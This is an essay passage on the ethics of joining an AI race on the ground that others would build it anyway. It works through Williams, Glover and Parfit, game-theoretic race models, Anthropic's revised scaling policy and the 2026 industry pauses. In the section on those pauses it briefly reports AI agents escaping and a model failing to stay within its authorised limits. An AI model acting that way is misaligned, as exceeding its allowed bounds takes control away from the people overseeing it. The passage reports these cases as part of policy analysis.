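A company that argues this way does not need to play down the danger. The more dangerous powerful AI is, the more it matters who builds it, so a higher estimate of the danger strengthens the case for taking part. The defence should also appeal to both sides of the dispute about intention and danger, because the company claims to have a good aim and to reduce the risk.

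Nearly every developer can use the argument, since a company only has to believe that it is more careful than its rivals, and they can't all be right. The argument also gives a company a reason to be among the leaders, but no reason to go faster than that requires. A company that is a year ahead could stop for most of the year and still be in front.

### George's job

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams tested the idea that a person may take on dangerous work to keep it from somebody worse. He imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. George's health is poor, and his wife has to work to support him and their small children, which strains the whole family. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The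 older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will continue without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

On the intent-based view, George may take the job. He wants an income and slower progress towards the weapons, and his plan would still succeed if nobody ever used them. But the same view may also permit the zealous man to take it, since he perhaps just loves chemistry or wants his country to be able to deter an attack, so it can't explain why the older chemist would rather George took it.

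Someone who compares expected values will say that George should accept, provided the older man is right about the facts. If the zealous man would produce a usable weapon in four years and George in ten, then by accepting, George gives the world six more years without it and also supports his family. Williams doubted this answer and objected to the idea that it was obvious.

Williams is concerned with integrity, which depends on a person's ability to act from his most important convictions. The utilitarian asks George to treat his opposition to these weapons as one factor in a calculation, and to drop it whenever other people's plans change the result. Williams thinks this leaves out the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he does himself. On this view, if George refuses and the zealous man makes a terrible weapon, the zealous man is specially responsible for making it.

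Even Williams didn't think that integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion case, Jim, a botanist in South America, finds a captain about to execute twenty villagers. The captain will release nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it, though he again denied that this was obvious. AI developers claim to be preventing something far worse than nineteen deaths, but they know much less than Jim, who can see the villagers and the guns. A company has to guess what its rivals would do over several years if it dropped out.

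Appealing to integrity also works better as a defence of people who refuse than as an argument against people who take part, because an engineer whose deepest conviction is that somebody must make AI safe might betray it by leaving. *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language article from the Ukrainian news site UA.News, reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of rushing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Anthropic can presumably replace him, perhaps with someone who worries less. If only the results matter, that counts against his resignation, unless his public accusation does more good than he could have done by staying.

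### Acts that make no difference alone

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined "if I don't do it, someone else will" in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each eats one villager's plate of a hundred beans. Later they feel guilty, so next time each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. If ten companies each bring a dangerous system forward by a month, none can dismiss its month as trivial.

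A bandit who stays at home leaves a hundred beans uneaten, though, whereas George's refusal may leave the weapons programme unchanged. Glover, who judged acts largely by their consequences, accepted the excuse when it was true. He thought people often apply it too quickly because they overlook side effects, such as the encouragement one person's participation gives others. He was also wary of Alexander Solzhenitsyn's principle that a person should at least make sure evil doesn't enter the world through him, because someone who follows it strictly may avoid doing wrong himself while things get worse for everyone else.

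Derek Parfit is less forgiving of this excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, although together they murdered him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act by itself makes nobody worse off. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If five companies could build a dangerous system, and it would never exist if they all stopped, all five belong to that group. The principle is harder to apply if a sixth company would then have started.

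Parfit's argument about the two gunmen defeats the excuse that taking part makes no difference. Anthropic claims that its participation makes things better, and neither gunman can claim that. Suppose one gunman fires only because he knows that the other's bullet would kill slowly and painfully, while his own will kill at once. Most people would judge him quite differently, as long as he is right about the bullets and couldn't have stopped the other man from firing.

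### How one entrant speeds up the others

The laboratory has one post to fill, and either George or the zealous man will take it. The founders of a new AI company add a laboratory, while their rivals carry on with theirs. So people who say that others would build it instead should usually say that others will build it too.

A careful new company can increase the risk of disaster if it makes its rivals hurry. Suppose that without it, the existing companies would build a powerful system with a 20% risk of disaster. The newcomer would run only a 10% risk and has a one in three chance of building the system first. If its rivals' risk stays the same, the total risk falls to about 17%. But if they hurry and their risk rises to 25%, the total is back at 20%. If their risk rises to 30%, the total is about 23%, which is higher than it would have been without the newcomer. The 10% must also be the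 newcomer's risk in a race, which may be higher than its risk with plenty of time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, develop this argument for countries, especially the United States and China. People who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower payoff to both sides racing, because haste raises the risk of disaster. They also assign a lower payoff to racing alone, because the winner may not gain enough superiority to dominate everyone else. For example, thieves could copy its model, or a frightened rival could sabotage its data centres. Their payoffs are 3 points each if neither side races, 1 each if both do, and 3 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one does.

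With these payoffs, racing no longer beats restraint against a rival that holds back. But it is still better against a rival that races, by 1 point to 0, so a country has reason to hold back only if it thinks its choice affects its rival's. If the rival is 90% likely to race when we do, holding back is better only if it cuts that chance below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, and they expect cooperation to bring further benefits, which would make the condition easier to meet. They think restraint would make a rival substantially less likely to race, because racing convinces the other side that it has no choice but to race too. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race. One reason to doubt that racing would be right in that case is that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival.

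In 2025 one could still argue that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and staff moved freely between leading laboratories and countries. That argument is less convincing for companies. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) treats it as obvious that they are racing, even if they don't like to say so in public.

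Predicting a race can help start one. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that talk of an unavoidable future attracts investment, makes acceleration seem legitimate and makes people afraid of missing out. He also doubts that AGI is feasible, but his point about inevitability doesn't depend on that. A founder who raises billions of dollars by telling investors that powerful AI is coming regardless has made his prediction more likely to come true, so he can't treat it as a fact independent of his own actions.

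### When racing is rational for each and bad for all

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how sensible competitors could race towards a disaster that they all expect to share. Two players can each launch AGI. With probability π, the launch is safe and the system is worth V. Otherwise, a catastrophe occurs and each player loses D, whoever caused it. The first player to launch pays I and, in the most extreme version, gets all of V. Its expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, while the other player's is −(1 − π)D.

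The harm from a catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Launching first is better for the player whenever πV is greater than I, however terrible the catastrophe would be. For example, if the launch is 80% likely to be safe, the system is worth 100 and the launch costs 10, then πV is 80 and I is 10, so launching first is better.

| Expected payoff to one player | Catastrophe costs each player 1,000 | Catastrophe costs each player 2,000 |
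|---|---|---|
| It launches first | −130 | −330 |
| Its rival launches first | −200 | −400 |
| Nobody launches | 0 | 0 |

Launching first beats coming second by 70 in both columns, although both players would be far better off if neither launched. Tan calls such situations the "suicide region". In this example, a player that expects its rival to launch will go first if the system is worth more than 12.5, but the launch isn't worth its risks to that player unless the system is worth at least 262.5. If the loss from the catastrophe is 2,000, the 262.5 rises to 512.5 and the 12.5 stays the same. So a greater danger widens the range of values in which racing leaves both players worse off, but it gives neither of them a reason to stop.

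The result requires that the winner takes nearly everything, that a catastrophe hurts both players equally, and that each player expects the other to launch if it waits. If a player that waited could count on its rival to wait too, it would be choosing between −130 for launching and 0 for waiting, and nobody would launch. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, and cites earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players who choose before the race starts can settle on mutual restraint if the danger exceeds the winner's advantage. The model assumes that rivals will build AI whatever a company does, so it can't prove that they will.

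The defence that one's own company is safer makes matters worse. Suppose each player believes that its own launch would be 85% likely to be safe and its rival's only 75%. If a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, each player would now launch first even if its system were worth nothing, because it expects to lose 160 by going first and 250 by waiting. At least one of them is wrong about being safer. Tan calls this the "saviour's trap". The people most afraid of AI are most at risk of falling into it, because the larger they expect the catastrophe to be, the more value they see in launching before a careless rival.

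Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A developer could be required to deposit a large sum before launching and lose it if it launched without an independent safety certificate. Governments could also guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, that share would have to be about 49% for the players to wait as long as would be best for them jointly. Few companies would volunteer that much, but any sharing helps. The real AI market may already be less winner-take-all than the model, since a company that comes second can still sell its products.

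### Whether the careful developer stays careful

Even if rivals would go ahead regardless, the defence works only for a company that is safer than they are. Anthropic's best evidence that it was safer used to be its promise to stop. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company's original safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

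On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation hasn't yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

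The new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting the industry standard itself. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to invent new biological weapons, for example, it recommends protections that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat. But it promises only to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use.

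In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the revision defends it in a personal capacity. The employee argues that Anthropic's old promise put enormous pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could have forced it to stop. A pause might also have failed as a warning, since there can be a long period when a company can't show that the risk is low and nobody can show that it is high. Anthropic had been in that position over biological weapons for more than nine months. The employee also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry, because some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity.

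These are serious reasons, and a promise that tempts a company to misread its own tests may do harm. But they show that being safer than others is too weak a standard, because it sets no limit on the risk. A company whose systems carry a 25% risk of disaster passes if its rivals' systems carry 30%, and if competition pushes the rivals to 60%, the company still passes with 55%. Each relaxation can be reasonable given what the others are doing, yet all the companies can become more dangerous while the most careful one stays the most careful.

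Competition also weakens safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are of little use if competition keeps a company from stopping. Better engineering by one company also does not reduce some of the dangers they list, such as a war that one country starts to prevent another from building AGI first.

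### The pauses of 2026

The essay defending the revision predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Several companies did slow down in 2026, though mostly after accidents and for short periods. OpenAI paused training twice after escapes by its agents, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

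In July, employees of frontier developers called in an open letter for companies to pace the frontier. Dario Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Sam Altman agreed almost at once, while Donald Trump was sceptical. Amodei published a second part on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns.

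That delay is the best evidence so far for Anthropic's claim to be more careful, because no accident forced it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. But smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

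Investors don't seem to have punished the company. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 16% on the day the essay was published. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks that slowing down suits the laboratories anyway, because each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic acted on conscience, but the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible is weaker too. However, a company may be able to withstand a six-week delay but not a two-year one.

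A company's willingness to pause also doesn't prove that its method will work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job properly. If the problem is harder than that, a careful company might only be building the same dangerous AI a little later.

### Stopping if others stop

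A developer could reply by promising to stop if the others do. Anthropic's revised policy includes two promises of roughly this kind about "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
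- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay until it does.

Neither promise applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation it cites to explain its change of policy. The company says it would strongly consider pausing even then. That is better than saying nothing, but it leaves the decision to the company when the pressure to continue is greatest.

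Promises to stop if others stop also have a logical weakness. If two companies each make this promise, they keep it whether they both stop or both carry on, so something has to make them stop together. Siegler compares the mood of August 2026 to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when every driver slows down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. Race officials wave the flag and penalise anyone who ignores it, but Siegler notes that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

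AI companies may not be allowed to agree on a slowdown by themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law would remove this problem, and Amodei now says that only a law can make everybody comply. He proposes, among other things, an initial waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. They didn't say what the government's role would be or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

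A national law does not bind other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years. They think countries could check on each other by tracking AI chips, which are expensive and hard to make. Under their draft agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 of the leading chips of recent years, together worth about $500,000, outside a monitored building. Tan thinks such checks would calm a race while everyone was far from AGI but could set off a sprint near the end, when a player that saw its rival about to win might launch an unsafe system first. He would therefore combine the checks with a guaranteed share of the prize.

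A company can answer the suspicion that it is using its rivals as an excuse by making a conditional promise, provided it works to bring the condition about. It would have to support rules that bind itself as well as others, let outsiders inspect it, and accept the burden when the rules arrive. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It is asking for federal law, and Amodei wants states to remain free to make stricter rules. But UA.News also reports that a draft bill the company was promoting in Congress leaked in October, and that one of its chief lobbyists then promised to revise the bill's language on overriding state laws.

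The people endangered by the race may still object. Suppose each of Parfit's gunmen had offered to lower his gun if the other did, and then both had fired. The offers would be a reason to blame them less, particularly if one man had kept repeating his while the other ignored it. But they would still have wronged the victim, who never agreed to let them settle the matter between themselves.

A company that relies on the defence also has to give it up once it is no longer true. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that when he asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work.
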